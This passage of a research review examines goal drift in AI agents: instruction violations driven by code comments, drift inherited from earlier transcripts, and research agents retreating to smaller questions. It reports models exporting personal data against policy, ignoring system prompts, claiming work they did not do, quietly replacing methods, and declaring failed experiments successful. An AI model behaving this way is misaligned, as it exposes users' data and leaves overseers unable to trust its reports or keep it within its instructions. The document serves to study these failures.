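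Grok showed the opposite bias on that platform. The judge model found deliberate violations by Grok only when the instructions required anonymised records and the comments argued for utility. In one case, Grok acknowledged the privacy policy and then exported names, email addresses and phone numbers because a comment from an "Analytics Lead" said that the models needed complete data. Saebo and colleagues suspect that Grok had weaker safety training than the other two models, but did not test this.

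### Whether the arguments were equally strong

The asymmetry could also come from stronger arguments for security and privacy. Three sample comments printed by Saebo and colleagues show why this is a concern. The mildest is a friendly tip from a fellow developer that argues for efficiency and ends with an assurance that there is no pressure. The most severe argues for privacy and warns that external auditors have found a critical problem, that large fines may follow and that managers will hear of any violation. The experimenters ranked the messages by severity and sampled across the ranks, so these three illustrate the range and do not establish an imbalance. However, it is hard to imagine an argument for efficiency being as forceful as a warning about legal penalties.

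The results address part of the objection. All three models worked under the same kinds of comments, but Grok leaned toward utility while the other two leaned toward privacy. A difference in the messages cannot explain these opposite leans, so at least some of the direction came from the models. The same reasoning applies to the payment service, where comments favouring security moved GPT-5 mini completely and Haiku 4.5 hardly at all. The instruction files were also about equally long and forceful on both sides, so neither set of rules was obviously easier to override.

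But the objection still applies to the lean that GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 shared. On the analytics platform, GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to export raw records until comments argued against them, and then violated the instructions almost every time. Any preference it had for privacy had no visible effect without those comments. The asymmetry is therefore mostly a difference in how the models responded to comments, so unequal comments would affect it.

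A cleaner experiment would use matched messages in which the same auditor threatens the same fine and only the demand changes. Arike and colleagues used the same frequency and intensity of pressure for all their models, but did not vary the intensity because they found no simple, objective way to measure it. Matched messages would avoid the need for such a measure, though some would be hard to believe because few regulators fine a company for protecting its customers' data too strictly.

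It is also unclear whether these violations were drift in the sense that matters to a supervisor. A note that the legal department has forbidden raw exports is, if true, new information about what the employer wants, and a careful employee would probably stop and ask. But the agent's instructions described the raw exports as legally authorised, which gave it a reason to continue. By silently following the note, the agent misjudged which source had authority, even if its motive was good.

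### Drift inherited from another agent

The rising violation rates in Saebo and colleagues' runs have at least two possible explanations. By the ninth task, the agent had read more comments, which could have persuaded it through repetition, and had written more code that broke the rules, which it could have imitated.

Arike and colleagues had already found signs that agents imitate their own earlier behaviour. In their goal-switching experiment, the agent's final goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. Most agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking, even without emails encouraging it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost perfectly on target after 64. Agents drifted more through inaction than through action, because they often bought the right new stocks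 but failed to sell the old ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single repeated token, which kept the distance from the original instructions the same but removed the examples of profit-seeking. Drift mostly fell to low levels. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, even if those replies pursue no goal. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

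Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the trading simulation between December 2025 and February 2026 with newer models. These included GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also changed the drift score to

$$GD_t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_t - M_t}{T_t}$$

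where $A_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal at step $t$, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and $T_t$ is the total. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, one with an even split scores 0.5, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. This score describes the agent's current position, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0. It also avoids setting one direction of movement to zero, although an agent that is already at 0 can still only err upward.

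With a profit goal and the usual pressure, all the newer models kept drift at or very near zero for 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The improvement over GPT-4o mini is real, but these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores of 0.51 to 0.93. Those scores came from the looser prompt, and Menon and colleagues used a prompt even more explicit than Arike and colleagues' strict one.

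They then took the transcript of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked each newer model to continue it for ten quarters. The instructions still required profit, and the same kind of pressure continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both ignored the pressure when they started from scratch, kept buying low-emission stocks. In one of these runs, Qwen3-235B described a clean energy holding as part of "our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions contained no such commitment. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the correct goal but often had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently went back to profit.

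Most models' results varied considerably between runs, and Menon and colleagues conclude that the models' resistance to drift is sensitive to small changes in context. A model can also resist one source of drift without resisting the other. GPT-5 mini was among the models least affected by an inherited history in this experiment, but it abandoned its instructions completely for the sake of security in the coding experiment.

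### When the goal changes partway through

Menon and colleagues also reversed the order of the goals in the switching experiment, so that the agent first cut emissions and then had to pursue profit. Most of the newer models noticed the change at the right time, and most had low drift by the end, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully return to profit. More models failed to return fully when they took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

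The failures were often partial. Most models invested each new budget in profitable stocks but kept the clean stocks they had inherited. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly identified profit as its sole objective, named two old holdings as prime candidates for sale, and then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole portfolio, but the behaviour is perhaps closer to a habit of leaving existing commitments alone.

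In another experiment, which they call goal reversal, the experimenters changed the goal partway through each run. (The reversal test that separates $s$ from $p$ instead gives opposite goals to separate groups of runs.) Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The experimenters then edited the system prompt to require low emissions, without a message announcing the change, and let the model continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Hybrid strategies were rare.

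This result shows that a history of pursuing profit can pull an agent away from low emissions, which the 2024 models had seemed to favour. But the experimenters only tested the change from profit to emissions, and emails in the second half also argued for profit. Without a test of the opposite change, we can't tell whether a history of cutting emissions would have been harder to abandon, as we would expect if training had given the models a preference for low emissions.

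### Ambiguous instructions and a hospital queue

Some apparent drift came from the wording of the instructions. Menon and colleagues compared Arike and colleagues' strict prompt with their own, which added a sentence saying that the agent's entire budget, including money in existing investments, should serve the goal. After taking over GPT-4o mini's portfolio, GPT-5 mini improved greatly with the added sentence, from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. Most other models improved little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more. The agent may have been unsure what the instructions covered, or it may have resolved the ambiguity in favour of what it already preferred. Menon and colleagues offer both explanations, but their experiment does not distinguish between them.

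How well a model generally obeyed its system prompt poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. In a direct test of obedience, the system prompt required profit and a user message immediately asked for low emissions instead. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it was susceptible to inherited drift. The Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. This test also ran in only one direction, so it cannot distinguish deference to the user from a preference for low emissions.

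The hospital simulation is a harder test of trained values, because most people would find the assigned goal objectionable. The agent managed an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent received reports of deaths and warnings of negligence charges. The score was the share of possible misorderings that the agent made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs can be in the wrong order, so one uninsured patient at the front of the queue gives a score of 0.5.

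Most of the newer models did not drift, even after 45 steps, which is evidence against the idea that trained values, in this case concern for patients, always override instructions once the stakes are high enough. The exceptions were standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models also recovered from GPT-4o mini's transcripts more easily than in the trading simulation, perhaps because sorting a queue involves fewer choices than managing a portfolio. Qwen3-235B still inherited some of GPT-4o mini's drift. Each condition had only five seeds and Menon and colleagues did not try the opposite goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about small preferences.

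### Separating a trained lean from a run's history

A lean from training should recur when the same model starts the same task afresh. A lean from history should follow the transcript: it appears when a model receives a certain history and goes away when it starts without one. In symbols, if $i$ numbers the histories and $j$ the continuations of each history, the drift of a continuation is

$$X_{ij} = m + h_i + e_{ij}$$

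where $m$ is the model's average lean on the task, $h_i$ is the effect of history $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever varies between continuations of the same history. The task and its tools also contribute to $m$, so recurrence across runs is necessary for a trained lean but does not prove one.

Many continuations of one history look just like a trained lean because they all share the same $h_i$. Suppose $h$ and $e$ each have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 20 continuations from a single history then typically misses $m$ by about 0.3, and adding more continuations barely reduces the error. Twenty separate histories with one continuation each would reduce it to about 0.1.

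In the goal-switching runs above, Arike and colleagues generated a single first phase for each model and started all 20 continuations from it. Menon and colleagues' main takeover experiment likewise used one GPT-4o mini run. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without one transcript shows convincingly that a history can cause drift, but not how often ordinary histories do so or in which direction the drift usually goes.

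Repeated fresh runs provide better evidence of a bias that comes from the model and the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) runs each task four times and measures how often agents exceed what the user authorised. For the three models with the highest drift rates, a task that produced drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs. If a model drifted at random in half of all runs, this figure would be only about 53%, so some tasks seem to provoke the same overstep repeatedly. However, a model that drifted at random in 80% of runs would reach about 80%, so the comparison depends on the overall drift rate.

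The two sources can also reinforce each other. For example, a weak trained preference might lead 60% of agents to one opening choice, after which each agent copies its own earlier behaviour. Every run would then drift far and look strongly committed, but 40% of the runs would be committed to the other option. If all the agents instead shared a research log from the first run, they would probably all continue in its direction, and the laboratory could mistake a chance result for a property of the model.

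An agent's errors can persist in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own past mistakes in its context. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites tests on Qwen3 models in which self-conditioning did not depend on model size and thinking removed it. Thinking was less effective in the trading tests, where it helped Gemini and Claude recognise the right goal but not always act on it.

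### From the simulations to research projects

These effects would probably differ in size for research agents. A trading agent chooses between two known goals, with one clearly right action at every step, while strangers lobby it for years of simulated time. A research agent seldom faces such persistent lobbying, so it could drift less toward trained values. But its instructions are far more ambiguous than any of these prompts, so a preference could influence it without conflicting with an explicit rule.

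The dependence on reasons found in the environment seems more likely to carry over to research agents, which read papers, code comments and documentation. Some of that material will argue for a value the model already holds. In the honesty project, an agent might plan to train a deceptive model, read a warning in the code about misuse, and replace the experiment with a survey. Whether current models decline safety research is a separate empirical question. Following the coding experiments, researchers could check whether the agent changes its plan after reading the warning, and compare that with its response to a similar note that argues for going ahead.

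Inherited drift has a closer counterpart in research, because long projects build on their own earlier work. A laboratory might use a cheap model for the early experiments and a stronger one later. If the first model equated honesty with a benchmark score, the second would be given months of plans and results based on that assumption. It might restate the original question correctly and design good new experiments but still keep the old benchmark at the centre of the project, much as the trading agents kept their old stocks. Showing the second model only recent work would remove evidence it needs. It would be better to give some agents the original request and the raw data without the earlier agent's interpretations, then compare their plans.

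Dividing work among agents can also bias how they interpret a goal. Shen and colleagues describe systems in which an agent puts its assigned role ahead of the overall goal, such as a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt. In a research team, such a verifier would reject the uncertain experiments on why honesty training wears off and accept the easily measured benchmark results. This could happen even if neither the underlying model's values nor the project's history favoured benchmarks.

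Explicit goal statements should help when the supervisor can name the goal the agent is likely to substitute, for example by specifying that a better benchmark score does not count as an explanation. They are less useful against substitutes that nobody has thought of, and an order to ignore everything else would also forbid legitimate refinement of the goal. Asking the agent what goal it is pursuing only partly protects against drift. The answers matched behaviour well for the 2024 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named the wrong goal. But several of the newer models named the right goal while leaving the money they had inherited in the wrong stocks. A supervisor who asks should also check which of the project's old experiments are still using the budget.

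## Replacing an ambitious question with a smaller one

The trading and coding agents drifted toward a rival goal that somebody was arguing for. A research agent can also drift from its goal without that pressure, by replacing an ambitious version of the question with a smaller one that it can finish. The evidence for this comes from only a few real research tasks.

### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question. The study used two questions, both from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

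The first question, called Personas, was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether the traits are independent of one another, and at least one test of an effect on behaviour that the agent had not directly trained.

The TabPFN question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when such a model became materially less accurate on new data, and the alarm had to work without the correct answers for that data. It also had to use something specific to these models, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary classifier.

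Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model use tools and hand work to subagents. Each had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for GPU experiments. They could always check their remaining time and money.

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, gave it 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents did nearly all of the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments. They did not fail for lack of a good starting point, since both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

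### How the questions shrank

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours, having tried only the first and seen some basic positive results. It had intended its main finding to be that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour. When an early test found no effect, it dropped this goal and spent computing time showing that the negative result held for larger models and a second model family. It later compared its approach with a rival method on an equal training budget, which overturned the paper's main claim. The agent's reviewing subagent noted that the paper no longer made a clear claim about controlling traits, "only a measurement claim".

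Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had rejected all six approaches it considered, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist, rather than looking for a seventh approach. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed signals cannot show that every signal would fail. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which dropped the requirement to exploit something specific to these models. Nguyen thought the alarm was largely copied from earlier work. The alarm's detection score, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones.

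Both agents had dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a rule that the agent could not start writing for 48 hours, which they added because agents in pilot runs had explored too little. But a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

Criticism narrowed the projects further. The agents sent their drafts to a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to several outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly answered fundamental objections by adding caveats and claiming less, although the Personas agent ran some of the stronger experiments requested in its first review. Africa observed that the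 Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

This way of handling criticism favors weaker claims. An agent can answer an objection by running a better experiment or by weakening the claim, and weakening the claim takes only minutes. If later rounds never restore what earlier rounds removed, the paper's claims can only get weaker with revision.

The agents had money left when they finished. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. After the Personas agent received its extension, it made one more serious attempt, a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. It could therefore take a risk late in the project, but it had not used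 its remaining time that way before the extension.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Seven of the twelve coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting instead.

Other agents have reported their work less accurately. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. An agent that misreports its work this way can narrow the project while keeping the ambitious question in the title, so a supervisor who reads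 only the paper would underestimate how much the project had narrowed.

### Weak tests and no way back

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the retreat to the order in which the agents worked. The agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first, on a small or artificial dataset, rejected it too early, and moved to the next. They repeated this until they were left with the weakest approach, which can happen even without a preference for easy questions.

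An invented example based on the honesty project shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the agent has three explanations for why honesty training wears off, which it ranks from most to least ambitious, and all three are partly true. It tests each one on a small model with a few dozen handwritten questions, and such a test detects a true effect 30% of the time. The agent keeps the first explanation that passes. If none passes, it writes a study of how a benchmark score declines. For independent tests with detection rate $p$, the chance of dropping $k$ true explanations in a row is

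$$(1-p)^k$$

which for three explanations is $0.7^3$, or about 0.34.

| Where the project ends | Test detects 30% of true effects | Test detects 80% of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambitious explanation | 30% | 80% |
| Second explanation | 21% | 16% |
| Third explanation | 15% | 3% |
| Benchmark study | 34% | 1% |

With the weak test, the benchmark study is the most likely single outcome, even though every explanation was true and the agent was aiming for the most ambitious one. If all three tests use the same flawed dataset, they may fail together, and the chance of ending with the benchmark study could reach 70%.

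Starting with the most ambitious explanation is still the better order. If the agent tested the three explanations in reverse, it would still end with the benchmark study 34% of the time, and the least ambitious explanation would have the best chance of surviving. If the outcomes are scored from 3 for the most ambitious explanation down to 0 for the benchmark study, the average result is 1.47 when the agent starts with the most ambitious and 1.16 when it starts with the least. A supervisor who measured drift from the agent's first plan would rank the two orders the wrong way round, because the average score falls 1.53 points below the first plan in the better order and rises 0.16 above it in the worse one.

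A stronger test, or a second, independent weak test before the agent gives up, would help more than a different order. The second weak test would cut the chance of losing all three explanations from 34% to about 12%, but it would take more computing time and produce more false alarms, because a false explanation would also get two chances to pass.

Bold hypotheses are usually less likely to be true than this example assumes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being true, and a false one passes either test 5% of the time. A hypothesis that fails the weak test still has about a 16% chance of being true, so the agent has learned very little and should not treat the question as closed. If it fails the stronger test, the chance drops to 5%.

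The two main runs fit this account only in part. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected one approach after another on thin evidence, but Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals it tried don't work. If so, the agent was right to drop them, and its mistakes were to generalise from them and to stop looking. The Personas agent fits the account well in one respect, since it gave up its main finding after one early test. But it had stopped exploring because the first method looked promising. It settled too early, and a stronger test of that method would not obviously have led it to try the others.

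### A check with another model, and the limits of five runs

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether OpenClaw had limited the first agent's performance. They gave the new agent the same budget and set Codex to restart it whenever it stopped early.

This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. Kirgis and colleagues again found underpowered experiments, no novel contribution and an honestly reported negative result. They give no grade from the original author for this run. The agent did find a dataset with real changes, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

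There were five runs: two Opus 4.8 pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs, and the check with GPT-5.6 Sol. They covered only two questions, and four used the same model. The runs show that this kind of retreat happens on real research tasks, but not how often it happens or whether other questions would produce it. Kirgis and colleagues plan more runs, including some with the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5.

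Several features of the study could have made the retreat look worse or caused some of it. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to each question. A software fault made OpenClaw reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. The feature most important for the direction of drift is that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. When the TabPFN agent's detectors failed, it could still finish by presenting that failure as its finding, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged this.

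The evaluation also had no human control group. The original researchers had months and far more computing time, so their papers don't show what people would do with six days. Some would probably narrow the question too, so the tendency may not be specific to AI agents.

The team's core members acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their essay on the results for AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the research. According to the paper, they consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near term. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the expert reviews and much of the raw material. A reader of the essay objected that the evaluation measures the model and its surrounding software together, since deciding when to stop exploring and when work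 is good enough depends on both. The Codex run partly answers this objection, but it changed both the model and the software, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### Simpler methods and familiar tools

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports a similar shift to a smaller goal, this time in the code. Its pipeline used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan four machine learning projects and Claude Code, running two Claude models from 2025, to carry them out, and three of the projects failed.

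| Project | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Agents that learn to adapt their signals to each new partner | The coding agent wrote a bare prototype and kept returning to an unmaintained library |
| Planning under uncertainty | Training a simulated environment and a search-based planner together | The agent replaced the search with a simpler method, and the test was too easy to show a difference |
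| Learning from images | Training a simulated environment on what images mean instead of their pixels | The agent's copy of the standard method performed 95% below published results |
| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) | Treating inconsistent answers as a warning sign | The detector failed, and the project became a study of why |

The planning project is the clearest case of an agent dropping the central idea. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and the cloud service's time limits kept cutting it off. The coding agent treated the slowness as an error to fix and rewrote the program around an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. It claimed that this preserved the project's core idea. The pipeline did not prevent the substitution, but a separate evaluation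 module later detected that the program's name, which had not changed, no longer described the method.

The retreat to familiar tools was a different problem, and it did not always make the work easier. In the Hanabi project, researchers told the agent to use another library, but when it ran into an error, it wrongly attributed the error to the new library and switched back to the old one. In the image project, a mention of "modern ML practices" led the agent to rewrite the standard method in PyTorch, although the original used TensorFlow. The agent had to rebuild everything from scratch, which introduced several of the errors that ruined the project. An agent that was only minimizing work would probably have kept the original code.

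The paper attributes these choices to training data, in which popular tools are common and records of failed attempts are rare. It quotes the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who say that published work on proofs seldom explains why an obvious strategy fails, so models place too much confidence in existing methods. This could explain why agents lean toward familiar methods even if they have no preference for easy projects.

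The pipeline could also reject ideas prematurely. At first it generated one minimal hypothesis per project, and even a minor coding error could lead it to revise the whole idea. The researchers responded by planning several hypotheses for each project, so that one failure would not determine the project's outcome.

The jailbreak project shows that a change to a smaller question can be justified. When the original detector failed, a revision module proposed investigating the failure. The resulting paper tested two model families on two benchmarks and found that the detector failed because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and it treated that consistency as a sign of safety. A conference for AI-written papers accepted the paper, mostly with borderline scores. The people running the pipeline had also lowered their ambitions, choosing this project for its feasibility over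 its novelty after the earlier ones had failed. The TabPFN agent also turned a failure into a negative result, but it claimed more than its tests supported and did not find a comparably valuable explanation.

These four projects can illustrate the retreat to smaller questions but not how often it happens, because the failure modes come from qualitative observation, without counts or controlled comparisons. One failure mode would also have the opposite effect. The models repeatedly declared success when an experiment had clearly failed, so they would sometimes have kept an idea they should have dropped.

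### Other explanations for the retreat

Poor judgment could account for much of this. An agent that can't tell a convincing experiment from a weak one will reject good ideas on bad evidence, and will give a fatal objection the same weight as a minor one. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same weakness when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after the pilot runs and it made broad changes based on a single example. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They sorted the failures from 800 runs on 100 tasks drawn from published science into 45 patterns, and concluded that agents don't habitually check results, revise what doesn't hold up or question their approach.

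The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software, which they take as evidence that the weakness lies in the models. The design supports this less well than they suggest, because no model ran in more than one software environment. They are also less confident in their labels for failures of judgment than in those for failures that leave a contradiction in the files. More importantly, poor judgment does not by itself favor smaller questions. An agent with poor judgment could just as easily spend six days on an ambitious theory that has no chance of working. Its errors would lean toward smaller questions because of weak tests, early rejection and a requirement to finish something.

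Kirgis and colleagues disagree about how to describe the problem. Some see a lack of creativity, because the agents had good initial ideas but could not devise new ones once those had failed. Others see "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents became committed to a view and could not use feedback to get out of it. The agents could have asked subagents with no knowledge of the failed work for a fresh approach, but they rarely did. If such subagents proposed better projects, that would favour lock-in over a lack of creativity. A clean start might not be enough, since *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that even a single model reading only its own output soon stops moving to new subjects. That study examined free conversation, not research.

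Agents may also choose smaller questions because they have a poor sense of time and money. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long research takes and underestimate how much they can do in an hour. An agent that believes it is nearly out of time would sensibly choose a smaller question. This explanation fits the Opus agents, which stopped exploring early and left most of their credit unspent. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because that agent overspent and still ended with weak tests and a negative result. Bad budgeting probably contributed in both cases, but better budgeting alone would not have been enough for the agents to identify which experiment was worth the money.

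Prompting may not be enough to correct any of this. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the instruction to explore for longer failed. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that was run in more than ten scientific fields. It lists limited persistence as a possible weakness of current models and reports failures that prompt changes do not easily fix. The system pairs each agent that produces something with an independent critic that looks for flaws in the output. A laboratory that copied this arrangement would need to have the critic examine abandoned ideas as well as surviving claims, or the criticism would again push only toward smaller claims.

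Trained caution is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers train models to admit uncertainty and avoid overclaiming, and an agent trained this way might keep weakening a claim until nobody could object to it. The heavily hedged papers fit this account. But the agents began with their boldest hypotheses, which a generally cautious agent would be unlikely to do, and the models in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* tended to overstate their results.

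Reluctance to produce harmful material, a narrower kind of caution, cannot explain the TabPFN run because nothing in that project was sensitive. It might have influenced the Personas run, where the agent chose to train the traits formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Its own reviewer called them "the friendliest possible case". The project then failed to produce any harmful behaviour to study, which Africa attributed largely to the small, handmade training sets. An agent reluctant to create a hostile persona would have chosen mild traits, but so would one that wanted traits it could measure by counting words. Researchers could test which explanation is right by offering the agent a ready-made dataset and word list for a hostile trait. That trait would then be as easy to measure as the mild ones, and they could see whether the agent still left it out.

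## Separate runs that settle on the same methods

Kirgis and colleagues gave each research question to a single agent. A laboratory with more computing power would probably run many agents in parallel and hope they explore different ideas. But agents that run the same model may not explore independently, because they learned from the same text, have the same trained habits, and can often read one another's results while they work. The best evidence comes from real machine learning research, though on problems with a fixed score. Other evidence comes from research ideas that no agent tested.

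### Why copies of one model overlap

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes two mechanisms that can make a model's ideas similar. The first is that training merges all of humanity's knowledge into one distribution, which every new session draws from, whereas people each know a small and unusual part of that knowledge, so a group starts from many different places. The second is fixation, which also affects people. The model generates each new idea with the earlier ones in its context, so early ideas shape later ones.

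Deng and colleagues tested this with ideas for fitness products. When they gave each session an ordinary person's persona, the sessions differed more from one another, but each session became more repetitive. Asking the model to write short titles first, and then to make them more different, reduced the repetition. With both changes, the model's ideas were more diverse than those of human participants. Prompting can therefore reduce the overlap, at least for product ideas.

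Research agents can also converge because they share findings. If a forum lists one method with a high score, every agent that reads the forum has a reason to try it. Isolating the agents would remove this influence, but they would still have the same training.

### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the models judged which of two chat replies was better.

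The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P$ is the strong model's performance after training with the new method, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 75% with the new method, the PGR is 0.75.

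Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, but they all posted findings to a forum and could download one another's code.

Each of these nine agents had received a different starting direction. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the directions as deliberately vague. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. A second team of nine worked without assigned directions, and its members soon settled on similar ideas. This team progressed more slowly and finished at almost three times the human score, which puts it a little below 0.69.

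### Entropy as a measure of research diversity

To measure how varied the agents' work was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each point:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. Entropy is zero if all the agents are in one family, and it is highest if they spread evenly over all the families. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to picture, since it gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy. The following examples use nine agents.

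| How the agents divide | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven on self-training, two on ensembles | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| All nine on self-training | 0 | 1 |

In the team without assigned directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigning directions prevented this.

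The result depends on how methods are grouped into families. Nine versions of self-training may differ in important ways, and they would count as diverse under a finer classification. Entropy also doesn't show which method a team has settled on, since nine agents all using self-training and nine all using ensembles both score zero.

That second limitation matters for telling a directional bias from random wandering. Suppose four teams each converge completely, so that entropy within every team is zero. If they chose four different families, the entropy of all their work combined is 2 bits. Each team probably followed an early accident. If all four chose self-training, the combined entropy is also zero, which suggests a shared lean. In general, for teams of equal size,

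$$H_{\text{all teams}} = \overline{H}_{\text{within teams}} + I$$

where $I$ measures how much the mix of families differs from team to team. Low entropy within teams shows convergence, but low entropy across teams is needed to show that the convergence has a consistent direction.

Wen and colleagues ran one team in each condition, so their entropy measurements cannot distinguish these cases. Their confidence bands come from resampling agents within a team, and those agents read the same forum. The assigned directions also contained information, so some of the directed team's advantage could have come from one especially useful hint. Another experiment could test this by giving that hint to all nine agents.

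Their development notes contain better evidence of a consistent bias. When they asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began, the pool was again heavily skewed toward areas such as self-training. Further sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. Because the preference came first, success in the experiments cannot explain it, though Claude may have known from published work that self-training often succeeds. Wen and colleagues describe these observations as consistent across many development runs but not validated at full scale.

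### Shortcuts and weak transfer

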